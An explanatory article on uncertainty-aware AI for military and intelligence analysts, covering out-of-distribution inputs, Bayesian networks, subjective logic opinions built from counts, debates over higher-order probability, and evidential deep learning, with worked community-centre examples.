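# Uncertainty-aware AI for situational understanding: recognising unfamiliar observations and signalling low confidence to analysts

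## What analysts need from a machine, and why unfamiliar observations mislead it

Uncertainty-aware artificial intelligence is the study of machine-learning systems that report how much relevant data each of their answers is based on. These reports are useful to doctors and self-driving car engineers, and to intelligence and military analysts, who often have to judge events with almost no precedent. Between 2016 and 2021, British and American defence laboratories funded a line of research aimed at these analysts.

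These analysts want to reach situational understanding. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) adopts a 2007 definition, in which a unit applies analysis and judgement to what it already sees of its surroundings, works out how the factors present relate to each other, and draws conclusions about threats, opportunities and gaps in its information. British military doctrine reaches the same idea in two steps. Situational awareness plus analysis gives comprehension, or insight, and comprehension plus judgement gives understanding, which includes foresight. For example, identifying a lorry in a drone image is awareness, while understanding means concluding that the lorry is part of a build-up for an attack and that nobody has looked at the railway yard since Tuesday.

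Braines, Thomas and colleagues, in *Subjective Bayesian Networks and Human-in-the-Loop Situational Understanding*, value machine learning for finding general patterns in large quantities of information, but judge it "generally useless for identifying gaps in information". Part of the reason is that an ordinary model picks from a fixed list of answers that doesn't include a lack of data. Preece and Cerutti would therefore divide the work between machines, which store, move and process data in bulk, and people, who bring perception, social and cultural awareness, creativity and broad background knowledge. Their list of machine strengths, taken from earlier work on visual analytics, also includes bias-free analysis. That overstates their strengths, since a model fitted to skewed records reproduces the skew.

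An analyst who receives a machine's output can pass it on, set it aside and reason from background knowledge, or send somebody to find out more. The choice depends on how far to trust that particular output, and the system's average accuracy is not enough to judge this. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) make the same point about medicine in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, where they write that a patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case rather than on average.

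### Unfamiliar observations

An example adapted from Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Aware AI ML*, illustrates the terms. A peacekeeping force works in a city district where one faction dominates. On any day the faction is either friendly or hostile towards the force, and attendance at its community centre is either normal or high. Attendance is visible from the street, but the force's analyst has to infer the faction's disposition. Intelligence reports give the disposition and attendance for 100 past days. A camera at the centre also sends pictures to a neural network, which labels each one "normal" or "high". A neural network is a program with many internal numbers that are adjusted by training on examples.

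The 100 days are the training data. The training distribution is the kinds of day that occur in the district and how often each occurs. Most learning methods assume that the records are independent draws from this distribution, and test results apply to tomorrow only if tomorrow comes from it too. An out-of-distribution observation is an input unlike those the training data would lead one to expect. A picture of the entrance under floodwater is an example, but a busy day at the centre is not, since the records contain plenty of busy days.

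*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) illustrates the problem with the example of a self-driving car that was trained in San Francisco and then has to drive in Boston in winter. Engineers who know the car will be used in Boston can prepare for snow. Changes that nobody foresaw are harder to handle, and no laboratory test can establish in advance that a model's confidence will still match its accuracy when they occur.

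Given a picture of the flooded entrance, an ordinary classifier still returns an answer, and possibly a firm one. It computes a raw score for each label, here *a* for "normal" and *b* for "high", and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{normal})=\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}}$$

Scores of 4 and 1 give "normal" a probability of 95 per cent, and so do scores of −4 and −7, because only the difference between the scores matters. If low scores mean a poor fit, a picture that fits both labels badly, but one slightly less badly, gets the same confident output as a picture that fits one label well. Rudner and Toner give the example of a postcode reader that must divide 100 per cent among the digits 0 to 9 even when the mark on the page is a squashed insect. Training a "none of the above" label to fix this would require examples of everything that might ever fall under it.

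Classifiers can also be overconfident about ordinary inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two pictures from the test set of ImageNet, a standard benchmark, that the image classifier EfficientNet wrongly labelled "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall", with 83 and 88 per cent confidence respectively. An analyst who distrusted only answers below, say, 80 per cent would have accepted both.

Some systems have a separate check on their inputs, and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating one that seems to have failed. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which drives a car under the driver's supervision, relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added a function to detect when conditions such as glare or dust degrade the picture. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either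 missed the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash, and it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the function might have affected three of the nine incidents.

These concerns are not yet a finding of a defect. In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). Glare and dust are also common, and Tesla's training images may well have included them, so the case is better evidence of a warning that came too late than of a gap in the training data.

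### A Bayesian network with two variables

The camera's network only processes images. To infer the faction's disposition from attendance, the analyst needs a model of how the two are connected, usually a Bayesian network. This is a graph in which each variable is a node and arrows run from each variable to those that depend directly on it, without forming a loop. Every variable has a conditional probability table, with a row for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of a full set of values, one for each variable.

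The example has one arrow, from disposition to attendance. Its numbers come from Kaplan and colleagues, who use them in a larger network for planning a supply route.

| Disposition | Probability of this disposition | Normal attendance, given it | High attendance, given it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hostile | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The faction is usually hostile, and when hostile it usually fills the centre. One morning, attendance is normal. The table gives the probability of each level of attendance for a given disposition, but the analyst needs the probability that the faction is friendly given normal attendance. Bayes' rule gives this as the probability that the faction is friendly and attendance is normal, divided by the overall probability of normal attendance.

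$$P(\text{friendly}\mid\text{normal})=\frac{0.8\times 0.1}{0.8\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9}=\frac{0.08}{0.17}\approx 0.47$$

The observation raises the probability of a friendly faction from 10 to 47 per cent. High attendance would have lowered it to about 2 per cent.

Suppose the table came from exactly 100 days of records. Ten days were friendly, and attendance was normal on eight of them. Ninety were hostile, and attendance was normal on nine of them. The 47 per cent is then 8 of the 17 days with normal attendance. If the force had kept records for 10,000 days in the same proportions, it would be 800 of 1,700, and the table and the answer would be identical. But as an estimate of the true share, 8 out of 17 has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, while 800 out of 1,700 has one of about 1. The network stores only the proportions, so this difference is lost. According to Braines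 and colleagues, one of the main defects of Bayesian networks is that they carry no information about how certain the trained model is.

The problem is worse when the records contain no examples of one kind of day. Suppose all 100 recorded days were hostile, ten of them with normal attendance. The row for friendly days then has no data, so whoever builds the network must choose its values. A common practice is to add one imaginary case to every count, which gives a friendly day a probability of 1 in 102 and splits its attendance evenly between normal and high. If today's attendance is normal, Bayes' rule then gives a 96 per cent probability that the day is hostile. The network gives this firm answer even though it has no data on friendly days.

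This problem arises quickly in larger networks. If ten two-valued variables point to a variable, its table needs 1,024 rows, and 100 days of records will leave more than nine-tenths of the rows blank.

### Chance and ignorance

The answer of 47 per cent mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Even with a perfect table, the analyst could not determine the faction's disposition from the attendance, because some hostile days are quiet and some friendly days are busy. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, and more data would not remove it. The 12 percentage points of possible error arise because the table has only 17 relevant days. Uncertainty from such a lack of knowledge is called epistemic, and more relevant data would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks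 no Swahili may put both at fifty-fifty, but a dictionary would settle only the meaning of the word.

Chance and ignorance call for different responses from an analyst. One can hedge against chance, for instance by sending an escort with the convoy whatever the faction's mood, while ignorance can be a reason to wait, decline to answer, or collect information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the distinction may be irrelevant to someone who must decide on the spot, and much of its value to analysts depends on having the time and means to look further.

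The border between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest, because whether uncertainty is aleatoric depends on what the records describe. If the force starts to record market days as well, it may find that all the busy friendly days were market days, which would explain what had looked like chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same effect with two overlapping classes of data points that separate cleanly once a second feature is added.

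Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, found a deeper difficulty that directly affects rare events. In a version of his construction adapted to the community centre, all the records come from ordinary weekdays, when the faction is as likely to fill the centre as to stay away. On public holidays it either always fills the centre or always stays away, and the force does not know which. If tomorrow is a holiday, no number of weekday records will help the force predict attendance, but a record from a single past holiday would show which rule the faction follows.

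Young proves from this case that a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty contradicts a standard definition of it. The measure is how much information learning the unknown rule would give about the answer, which here is the entire one bit of uncertainty. The definition counts only uncertainty that more training data would reduce, and here there is none. His remedy is to state which data one means, as the word "relevant" does in the definition above.

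He also calculates that when a small share of the records does come from holidays, the uncertainty falls, but the number of records needed to reduce it grows in inverse proportion to that share. If the expected number of holidays among the records is at most one half, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains. For an analyst, this means that "collect more data" can be bad advice, because watching the centre for another thousand weekdays might tell the force nothing more about tomorrow.

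Others doubt that the vocabulary is sound. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a learner with only two hypotheses left that completely disagree, much like the force's two holiday rules. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses remaining. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradictory and offers a replacement. Under either view, it makes sense for an analyst to ask whether looking elsewhere would change the answer, but a number labelled "epistemic uncertainty" means little until its makers define the term.

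### The 2018 argument for reporting uncertainty and its source

Kaplan and colleagues claim that a trained machine learning system can interpolate among its examples but cannot extrapolate to a case far from all of them. They add that most systems have no internal check on how the present case compares with the training data, and so can lead a person, or worse, an automatic controller, into a bad decision. People, by contrast, can connect scattered facts in a situation without precedent, but they are prone to confirmation bias, groupthink and loss aversion.

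The proposed system, which Kaplan and colleagues call uncertainty-aware, rates each of its inferences by how similar the case is to the training data and how much relevant data there is. It reports this rating with an explanation of where the uncertainty comes from. The user can then act on the answer, think harder, or look for more information. The explanation matters as much as the rating, because a bare "low confidence" warns analysts without helping them decide what to do, whereas "only 17 of the recorded days resemble today" shows them what information is missing.

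Three scenarios from outside the battlefield illustrate this need. At a large public event, a photograph on social media or a street camera reveals a group that the police know well but that has never appeared at this kind of event and has no known political connection with it. In drugs policing, officers in the countryside find someone under the influence of a substance common in cities, where its use is associated with predictable gang activity. In public health, a disease that existing services easily detect breaks out where nobody has seen or studied it, such as a tropical disease in a polar region.

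In all of these examples, the object is familiar and the setting is new. Face-matching software may correctly identify the group with 99 per cent confidence, but nobody has data on the group's intentions at an event of this type, the drug's supply chain in a village, or the spread of the disease in the cold. A warning triggered only by strange-looking images would not fire in any of these cases. In the community centre example too, the head count can be certain while the conclusion about the faction rests on 17 days of data. Kaplan and colleagues therefore want both the neural network that processes the raw data and the Bayesian network that reasons from its output to be uncertainty-aware. For both, they use subjective opinions, which keep a measure of the evidence alongside each probability.

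Kaplan and colleagues' scenarios are illustrations not tied to any real incident, so they show that such cases are conceivable but not how often they occur. The claim that learning systems cannot extrapolate is stronger than the argument requires. The argument requires only that answers become less reliable away from the training data and that stated confidence does not fall to match. Rudner and Toner support this weaker claim, noting that a model that is well calibrated on familiar data, meaning that its confidence agrees with how often it is right, is not guaranteed to stay so on different data.

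This also counts against the proposal, because a confidence rating is itself the output of a trained model, and nobody can check it beforehand against events that nobody has imagined. Rudner and Toner warn that a system may display high confidence and still be wrong when an observation falls outside its training and testing, which can create a false sense of security. An uncertainty-aware system is useful only if it fails this way less often than an ordinary one. Experiments need to test whether it does, and whether people who see the ratings trust the machine more when they should and less when they should not.

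### The research programme and its operating conditions

The 2018 paper came out of the Distributed Analytics and Information Science International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA), which the US Army Research Laboratory and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory set up in 2016. IBM led the consortium, whose partners included Cardiff University, the University of California at Los Angeles, BAE Systems and Airbus (Brady, 2016, *Army lab announces new alliance with UK Ministry of Defence*). The two governments made up to $80 million available over ten years, according to Cardiff University's *international alliance on distributed analytics via artificial intelligence and machine learning*, but the programme ran for five. By its own count, DAIS ITA involved about 70 researchers, funded about 36 doctoral students and produced 494 external publications. Its remit was basic research in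 several areas, including uncertainty-aware AI, military networks and data sharing between allies.

Pham, Cirincione and colleagues, in *Distributed Analytics and Information Science*, described the expected working conditions before the programme began, and Preece and Cerutti later gave a similar list. Labelled data are scarce, partly because important events are rare and partly because allies restrict what they share. Situations change quickly, so last month's records may describe a distribution that no longer exists. Incoming data are noisy and incomplete.

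Adversaries also try to deceive the algorithms, which is a problem for systems that rate their confidence by how closely an observation resembles past data. Such a system can lower its confidence when something looks odd, but an opponent who knows this has an incentive to make a hostile act look ordinary.

Units at the edge of a network also have little bandwidth, energy or computing power and cannot rely on a central service, so any estimate of uncertainty must require little enough computation to run on the spot. In a set of Army slides, *Uncertainty-Aware AI&ML for Effective Decision Making*, Kaplan (2018) lists small samples, "dirty data", deception and limited communications among the research gaps, and includes explanations of uncertainty for the user among the things a system must provide. Those users are mostly generalists, not data scientists, as Pham and colleagues point out, so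 reporting uncertainty as distribution parameters would be of little use to them.

Preece and Cerutti add that little of this is specific to armies, and that government and public services often work under the same conditions. Evidence from real operations is limited. DAIS ITA's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a summary for defence readers, reports tests of the initial methods on simulated and academic data sets and calls for military data sets to evaluate them further. Tomsett, Kaplan and colleagues (2019) came somewhat closer to practice in *Uncertainty-aware Situational Understanding*, with a case study they developed with professional intelligence analysts.

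## Recording how much evidence lies behind a probability

The computer scientist Audun Jøsang introduced subjective logic in 1997 to calculate with probabilities that are themselves uncertain. It replaces a single probability with an opinion, which consists of a belief in each possible value and an uncertainty mass for whatever the evidence leaves open. The beliefs and the uncertainty mass add up to one. In *Subjective Logic*, Jøsang (2013) would give no uncertainty mass to an even chance that a fair coin lands heads, but would give a considerable one to an even chance that there is life on a planet in some particular solar system. Kaplan and colleagues build their opinions from counts of past cases, so each part of an opinion has a plain statistical meaning.

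### From counts to an opinion

Suppose the peacekeeping force recorded attendance at the community centre on 18 days when it knew the faction was hostile. Attendance was high on 16 days and normal on 2. Each recorded day is an instantiation, a case that gives values to the network's variables. The analyst wants to know *p*, the long-run share of hostile days on which attendance is high.

Before looking at the records, the analyst treats every *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the days are independent, a particular sequence of *n* high days and *m* normal days has probability $p^n(1-p)^m$. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the flat prior and rescales it:

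$$f(p)=\frac{p^{n}(1-p)^{m}}{B(n+1,\,m+1)}$$

Here *B* is the constant that makes the total probability one. The result is a beta distribution with parameters α = *n* + 1 and β = *m* + 1. For the 18 days it is beta(17, 3). This curve over the possible values of *p* peaks at the observed share, 16/18, and would get narrower with more records.

The two parameters add up to the Dirichlet strength, *s* = *n* + *m* + 2. Braines and colleagues use it to convert the counts into belief *b* that attendance will be high, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*:

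$$b=\frac{n}{s},\qquad d=\frac{m}{s},\qquad u=\frac{2}{s}$$

With *s* = 20, the opinion is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). An analyst who needs a single number shares the uncertainty mass equally between the two values. This gives the projected probability *P*, which is also the mean of the beta distribution. The variance measures how far the true *p* is likely to lie from it:

$$P=\frac{\alpha}{s}=b+\frac{u}{2},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{P(1-P)}{s+1}$$

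For the 18 days, *P* is 17/20, or 0.85, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / 21, about 0.08. The table compares these values with those for no records, and for fewer and more records in the same ratio of eight high days to each normal one.

| High days | Normal days | Opinion (*b*, *d*, *u*) | Projected probability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 |
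| 8 | 1 | (0.73, 0.09, 0.18) | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 2 | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 160 | 20 | (0.88, 0.11, 0.01) | 0.88 | 0.02 |

An ordinary probability table would show 0.89 in each of the last three rows.

Jøsang calls the opinion (0, 0, 1) vacuous. He calls an opinion with no uncertainty mass dogmatic, because justifying it would take infinitely many cases. Every entry in an ordinary Bayesian network is dogmatic in this sense. In the network with no records of friendly days, the uniform prior splits attendance on those days evenly, as the added imaginary cases did, but the opinion is vacuous, so the lack of data stays visible. The network then needs additional methods to carry that uncertainty through to its conclusion about the faction.

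The uncertainty mass depends only on the number of cases, whereas the standard deviation also depends on their outcomes. Nine high days and nine normal ones would leave the uncertainty mass at 0.1 but raise the standard deviation from 0.08 to 0.11. An unexpected outcome can move the two measures in opposite directions. If attendance is normal on the nineteenth day, the uncertainty mass falls slightly because there is one more record, but the standard deviation rises from 0.078 to 0.084.

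All of this assumes the days are independent and the faction's habits have not changed. If ten of the 18 reports came from one informant repeating the same story, a strength of 20 would overstate the evidence, and the opinion would not show the repetition.

### What the prior contributes

The uniform prior amounts to two imaginary days, one high and one normal. With 18 real days, they lower the estimate from 0.89 to 0.85, and with 180 they lower it by less than half a percentage point. They have a much larger effect after a single high day, when the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1. The formula for *n* high days and *m* normal ones, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 2), is Laplace's rule of succession. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) still uses it unless domain knowledge justifies another choice.

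Such knowledge often exists. Jøsang describes a doctor who knows nothing about a new patient. An even split would put the chance that the patient has a given infectious disease at 50 per cent, which is absurd for most diseases. His full theory therefore adds a fourth number to the opinion, the base rate *a*, which is the probability to assume in the absence of evidence. It determines how the uncertainty mass is shared out, and the imaginary cases follow the same proportions:

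$$P=b+a\,u,\qquad \alpha=n+aW,\qquad \beta=m+(1-a)W$$

*W* is the number of imaginary cases, normally 2. With *a* = ½, these formulas reduce to the earlier ones.

*Subjective Networks*, by Ivanovska, Jøsang and colleagues, gives the example of a doctor who tests a patient for depression, which 5 per cent of the population has, and arrives at an opinion of 0.6 belief, 0.3 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty. The projected probability of depression is 0.605, and it would be 0.65 if the base rate were 50 per cent. Before any tests, the projected probability would equal the base rate, so the same two figures would be 0.05 and 0.5. The formulas can also convert an opinion into an amount of evidence. With an uncertainty of 0.1, this doctor's judgement has the weight of 18 observed cases, 12 for and 6 against. That is a lot to claim from a few tests, and the doctor may not realise that the opinion implies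 it.

A base rate with the weight of two cases works badly for rare events, which are often the ones that interest intelligence analysts. Suppose attacks occur on one day in 1,000, and the last 20 days were quiet. A base rate of one half puts the probability of an attack tomorrow at 1/22, about 4.5 per cent, which is far too high. Using the true base rate with *W* = 2 gives about 1 in 11,000, which is far too low, because 20 quiet days are to be expected when attacks are this rare. A base rate that comes from long records needs a correspondingly larger weight.

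The weight is also hard to choose when a variable has many values. The Dirichlet distribution generalises the beta to *K* values. A uniform prior then adds one imaginary case for each value, so Kaplan and colleagues set the uncertainty mass at *K*/*s*. *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2022) gives the example of a variable with 100 possible values, one of which has occurred 100 times and the others never. The uniform prior adds 100 imaginary cases, so the projected probability of the value that always occurred is only about one half.

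Jøsang and colleagues propose a prior weight that starts at *K*, the number of possible values, and drops quickly towards 2 as evidence arrives. With 100 values, it falls to about 3 after one observation. This gives sensible numbers, but the prior then depends on how much data the analyst has seen, which ordinary Bayesian updating does not allow. They also reject the well-known Jeffreys prior, partly because its weight of *K*/2 becomes just as unwieldy when there are thousands of values. For two values, the Jeffreys prior adds half an imaginary case to each side. After three successes and no failures, it gives a probability of success of 0.875, while the uniform prior gives 0.80, and the data do not favour either prior.

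### Does the notation add anything?

Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014), in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, argue that opinions are largely Glenn Shafer's 1976 belief functions under a new name. One of the three masses is redundant, since they add up to one, and they can be turned into a single probability in many defensible ways. For an opinion with belief 0.1, disbelief 0.4 and uncertainty 0.5, splitting the uncertainty evenly gives a probability of 0.35, while using a base rate of one third gives 0.27. Without such an assumption, in their view, the opinion fixes only an interval, from 0.1 to 0.6. They also dispute the link between opinions and beta distributions.

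These objections have less force when the opinion comes from counts, because Bayes' rule then gives the beta distribution directly and the opinion simply restates it. But they do show that an opinion is easy to misread. On the interval view, the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) places the probability between 0.8 and 0.9, but under beta(17, 3) the chance that the true value lies in that range is only about 47 per cent. The uncertainty mass measures how little evidence there is, and an analyst who treats it as a margin of error will be overconfident.

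### Pearl's objection

A deeper objection applies to any probability of a probability. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of Bayesian networks, raised it at a 1987 workshop in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, which begins with the problem of meaning. Probabilities normally apply to statements that someone could check. An analyst can check tomorrow whether attendance is high or normal, but observing a single day cannot show that the probability was 0.85.

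He then considers a bet on one toss of a coin minted in a crooked gambler's basement. With no idea which way the coin might be biased, he would have to bet as though it were fair. The mathematics supports him. If a bet wins *G* with probability *p* and loses *L* otherwise, averaging over every possible *p* leaves only the mean:

$$\int_0^1\big[pG-(1-p)L\big]f(p)\,dp \;=\; PG-(1-P)L$$

Two analysts with the same projected probability should therefore make the same choice, even if one has 18 days of records and the other has 18,000. Kyburg, in *Higher Order Probabilities* (1987), proves this for any choice among actions. The two layers of probability can always be merged into one joint distribution, and he concludes that the second layer adds nothing conceptually to representing uncertainty. But he also grants that second-order probabilities reflect a person's willingness to change the first-order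 ones when new evidence arrives.

Pearl accepts that people are surer of some probabilities than of others, but argues that an ordinary probabilistic model already contains the difference. Suppose the gambler's coin has a 0.8 probability of being fair, a 0.1 probability of landing heads 60 per cent of the time, and a 0.1 probability of landing heads 40 per cent of the time. The probability of heads is 0.5, but learning how the coin was made could change it. Confidence in an estimate is low when unsettled facts that could change it are reasonably likely to be true.

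This disagreement is more about notation than substance. The analyst at the community centre can treat the unknown share *p* as another variable in the model, with an arrow to each day's attendance. The beta distribution is then an ordinary first-order distribution over that variable. Pearl's argument therefore gives no reason to discard the spread, though it does show that the spread should not change a one-off decision that cannot wait.

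### Why the spread matters before a decision

Take two beta distributions with a mean of 0.5. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior with no data, and beta(50, 50) corresponds to 49 successes and 49 failures. For a single immediate bet they are interchangeable. Now three successes arrive. Each adds one to α, so the estimates become:

$$\frac{1+3}{2+3}=0.80\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{50+3}{100+3}\approx 0.51$$

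When an estimate with Dirichlet strength *s* is updated with *k* new cases, those cases have a weight of *k*/(*s* + *k*) in the result. An analyst therefore needs the strength as well as the projected probability to work out how far new evidence should move the estimate.

The amount of evidence behind a probability also affects whether it is worth collecting more. Heckerman and Jimison's *A Bayesian Perspective on Confidence* describes a man who can bet $5,000 at even odds on a football team. His probability of a win ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on whether the star player is suspended, whether the pitch is dry and whether the players get a bonus. The mean is 0.53, so betting now has an expected value of $300. If he can wait until just before the match, he will know all three facts. The worst combination has a probability of about 0.14 and would give the bet an expected loss of $1,000,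 but he could then decline it. The option to wait is therefore worth about $140. If the three facts could not change his probability from 0.53, waiting would be worth nothing.

The same calculation works for the two beta distributions. Suppose an analyst can stake $100 at even odds on a success, or decline, and can first watch one case. Under beta(1, 1), a success raises the estimate to 2/3 and makes the bet worth about $33, while after a failure, the analyst would decline. The two outcomes are equally likely, so watching is worth about $17. Under beta(50, 50), watching is worth about 50 cents. Heckerman and Jimison recommend comparing this value with the cost of finding out more, and treating low confidence as a flag that more information might be valuable. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) similarly recommends giving people who use a model's predictions a distribution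 over the rate of an event when they could hold off and gather information.

The spread can matter even when nobody can gather more information, if the outcome depends on more than one case. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) compares two people who both give a coin a 1/3 chance of tails. The first thinks each toss is independent with that probability, while the second thinks the coin always lands the same way and has a 1/3 chance of being the all-tails kind. The first therefore gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, and the second gives it 1 in 3. Similarly, three successes in a row have a probability of 25 per cent under beta(1, 1) and 13 per cent under beta(50, 50). The same applies when a commander sends three convoys down one road, because an error in the estimate for that road affects all three.

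### Limits of the reply

A wide spread shows that more information would help, but not whether that information is available. Pearl discusses a patient with a 10 per cent chance of stomach cancer. A specialist may reasonably delay an invasive examination until after questioning the patient, then go ahead with it even though the estimate is still 10 per cent, because no further question would change it. If the patient refuses to answer any questions, questioning can't change the estimate either, but the specialist has no reason to be more confident in it. An analyst likewise has to ask separately what the evidence is worth and whether anybody can collect it.

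New evidence can also lower confidence. Young proves that an observation may create epistemic uncertainty where there was none. Suppose the faction sends its members a coded order to come to the centre or stay away. A secret key, equally likely to be in either of two settings, determines whether the order means the opposite. Before the force intercepts the order, learning the key would not help it predict whether members will come. Afterwards the odds are still even, but learning the key would tell the force whether they will. An opinion built from counts cannot represent this change, because every new case strengthens it.

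Pearl gives another example that counts represent badly, in which a machine makes 49 per cent double-headed coins, 49 per cent double-tailed coins and a few fair ones. The probability of heads is 0.5 before any tosses and still 0.5 after one head and one tail, but by then the coin must be fair, so that probability is no longer uncertain. The same two tosses update a uniform prior only to beta(2, 2), which is still very broad. Counts summarise the evidence well when the analyst knows little about the process beyond the past cases, but poorly when there is a specific theory of how the process works.

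*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* asks why anyone should be certain of the second-order distribution while being uncertain of the probability it describes, and notes that small errors at either level can change a decision. With 160 high days and 20 normal ones, the estimates from the uniform and Jeffreys priors differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point, so the choice of prior hardly matters. With three cases, as above, they differ by more than seven points. The spread is therefore least reliable when data are few, which is also when analysts most need it.

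A table of counts makes the evidence explicit. A neural network does not count the past pictures that resemble a new one, so it has to learn how much spread to report. However, its training examples contain only outcomes, not the true distribution over probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* cites a 2022 result by Bengs and colleagues that, for this reason, a network cannot learn a faithful measure of second-order uncertainty just by minimising its prediction error.

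## How a neural network can report that an input is unfamiliar

A classifier's confidence can rise as its input moves away from everything in the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that this almost always happens in networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), standard components that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

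Because of these units, the network's raw scores are piecewise linear. The possible inputs fall into a finite number of regions, and within a region each score is a fixed weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Now take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number *t*. Since there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the scores of two labels is

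$$f_1(tx)-f_2(tx)=t\,(v_1-v_2)\cdot x+(a_1-a_2)$$

where the *v*s are that region's weights and the *a*s its constants. The gap keeps growing with *t* unless the two weighted sums happen to be equal. Softmax, the formula that earlier turned scores of 4 and 1 into 95 per cent confidence, depends only on such gaps. Doubling that gap of 3 gives the leading label 99.8 per cent, and doubling it again gives 99.9994 per cent.

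Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a photograph cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this keeps a network's confidence below complete certainty. That confidence can still be high when the answer is wrong. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) gradually rotated a handwritten 1 and gave each version to LeNet, a small image classifier trained only on upright digits. LeNet gave a high probability to 2 when the digit was rotated between 60 and 100 degrees, and to 5 between 110 and 130 degrees.

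Hein and colleagues' remedy adds artificial inputs to the training and penalises confidence on them. For each one, the training procedure also searches nearby for the input with the highest confidence and penalises that confidence. The method greatly reduced confidence far from the training data and left the error rate on ordinary images about the same. However, the designers must choose the artificial inputs, a weakness that several later methods share.

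### Four test points

Kaplan and colleagues use a drawing to show what a network should report. It contains training examples from two classes, crosses and circles, and four new points. One new point lies among the crosses and another among the circles. Each should get a high belief in the class around it and a low uncertainty mass. The third point lies between the classes, with equally many examples of each nearby. This evidence is plentiful but conflicting, so the point should get a belief of about one half in each class and a low uncertainty mass. The fourth point is far from all the examples, so it should get little belief in either class and a high uncertainty mass.

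Softmax can handle every point except the distant one. It may label that point with near certainty. Even if it gives each class a probability of 50%, an analyst cannot distinguish that result from the same result for the point between the classes. Additional relevant data would help only at the distant point.

A real system cannot measure these distances between raw pixels. If the camera at the community centre moves slightly, nearly every pixel changes even though the scene is the same. The network therefore has to find features that place similar scenes close together, then turn closeness into an amount of evidence without storing all the training pictures.

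### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, changes the last step of the network and how it is trained. It replaces softmax with a function that cannot go below zero, such as another ReLU, and the network then outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$ for each label. The network estimates this evidence from the picture and uses it in place of the counted days. Adding one gives the Dirichlet parameter, $\alpha_k=e_k+1$, and the strength *S*, the beliefs, the uncertainty mass and the projected probabilities $P_k$ follow as they do from counts.

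Suppose the camera's network has three labels: "normal", "high" and "closed". The table gives outputs that would match Kaplan and colleagues' drawing, with each triple in the same order as these labels.

| Picture | Evidence | Strength *S* | Beliefs | Uncertainty mass | Projected probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary quiet day | (27, 0, 0) | 30 | (0.90, 0, 0) | 0.10 | (0.93, 0.03, 0.03) |
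| A day between quiet and busy | (12, 12, 3) | 30 | (0.40, 0.40, 0.10) | 0.10 | (0.43, 0.43, 0.13) |
| The flooded entrance | (0.75, 0, 0) | 3.75 | (0.20, 0, 0) | 0.80 | (0.47, 0.27, 0.27) |

The last two rows have similar top probabilities, 0.43 and 0.47, but very different uncertainty masses.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which is a number for how bad an output is given the correct label. Let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Sensoy and colleagues take the squared distance between these values and the class probabilities, and average it over the Dirichlet distribution:

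$$L=\sum_k (y_k-P_k)^2+\sum_k\frac{P_k(1-P_k)}{S+1}$$

The first sum is the error of the projected probabilities and the second is their variance. For the quiet day, the loss is about 0.01 if the correct label is "normal" and 1.81 if it is "high". An output with no evidence has a loss of 0.83 for any label. Training therefore favours evidence for labels that the network usually gets right, and favours no evidence over strong evidence for a wrong label. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on logarithms, but these were less stable and produced excessive beliefs.

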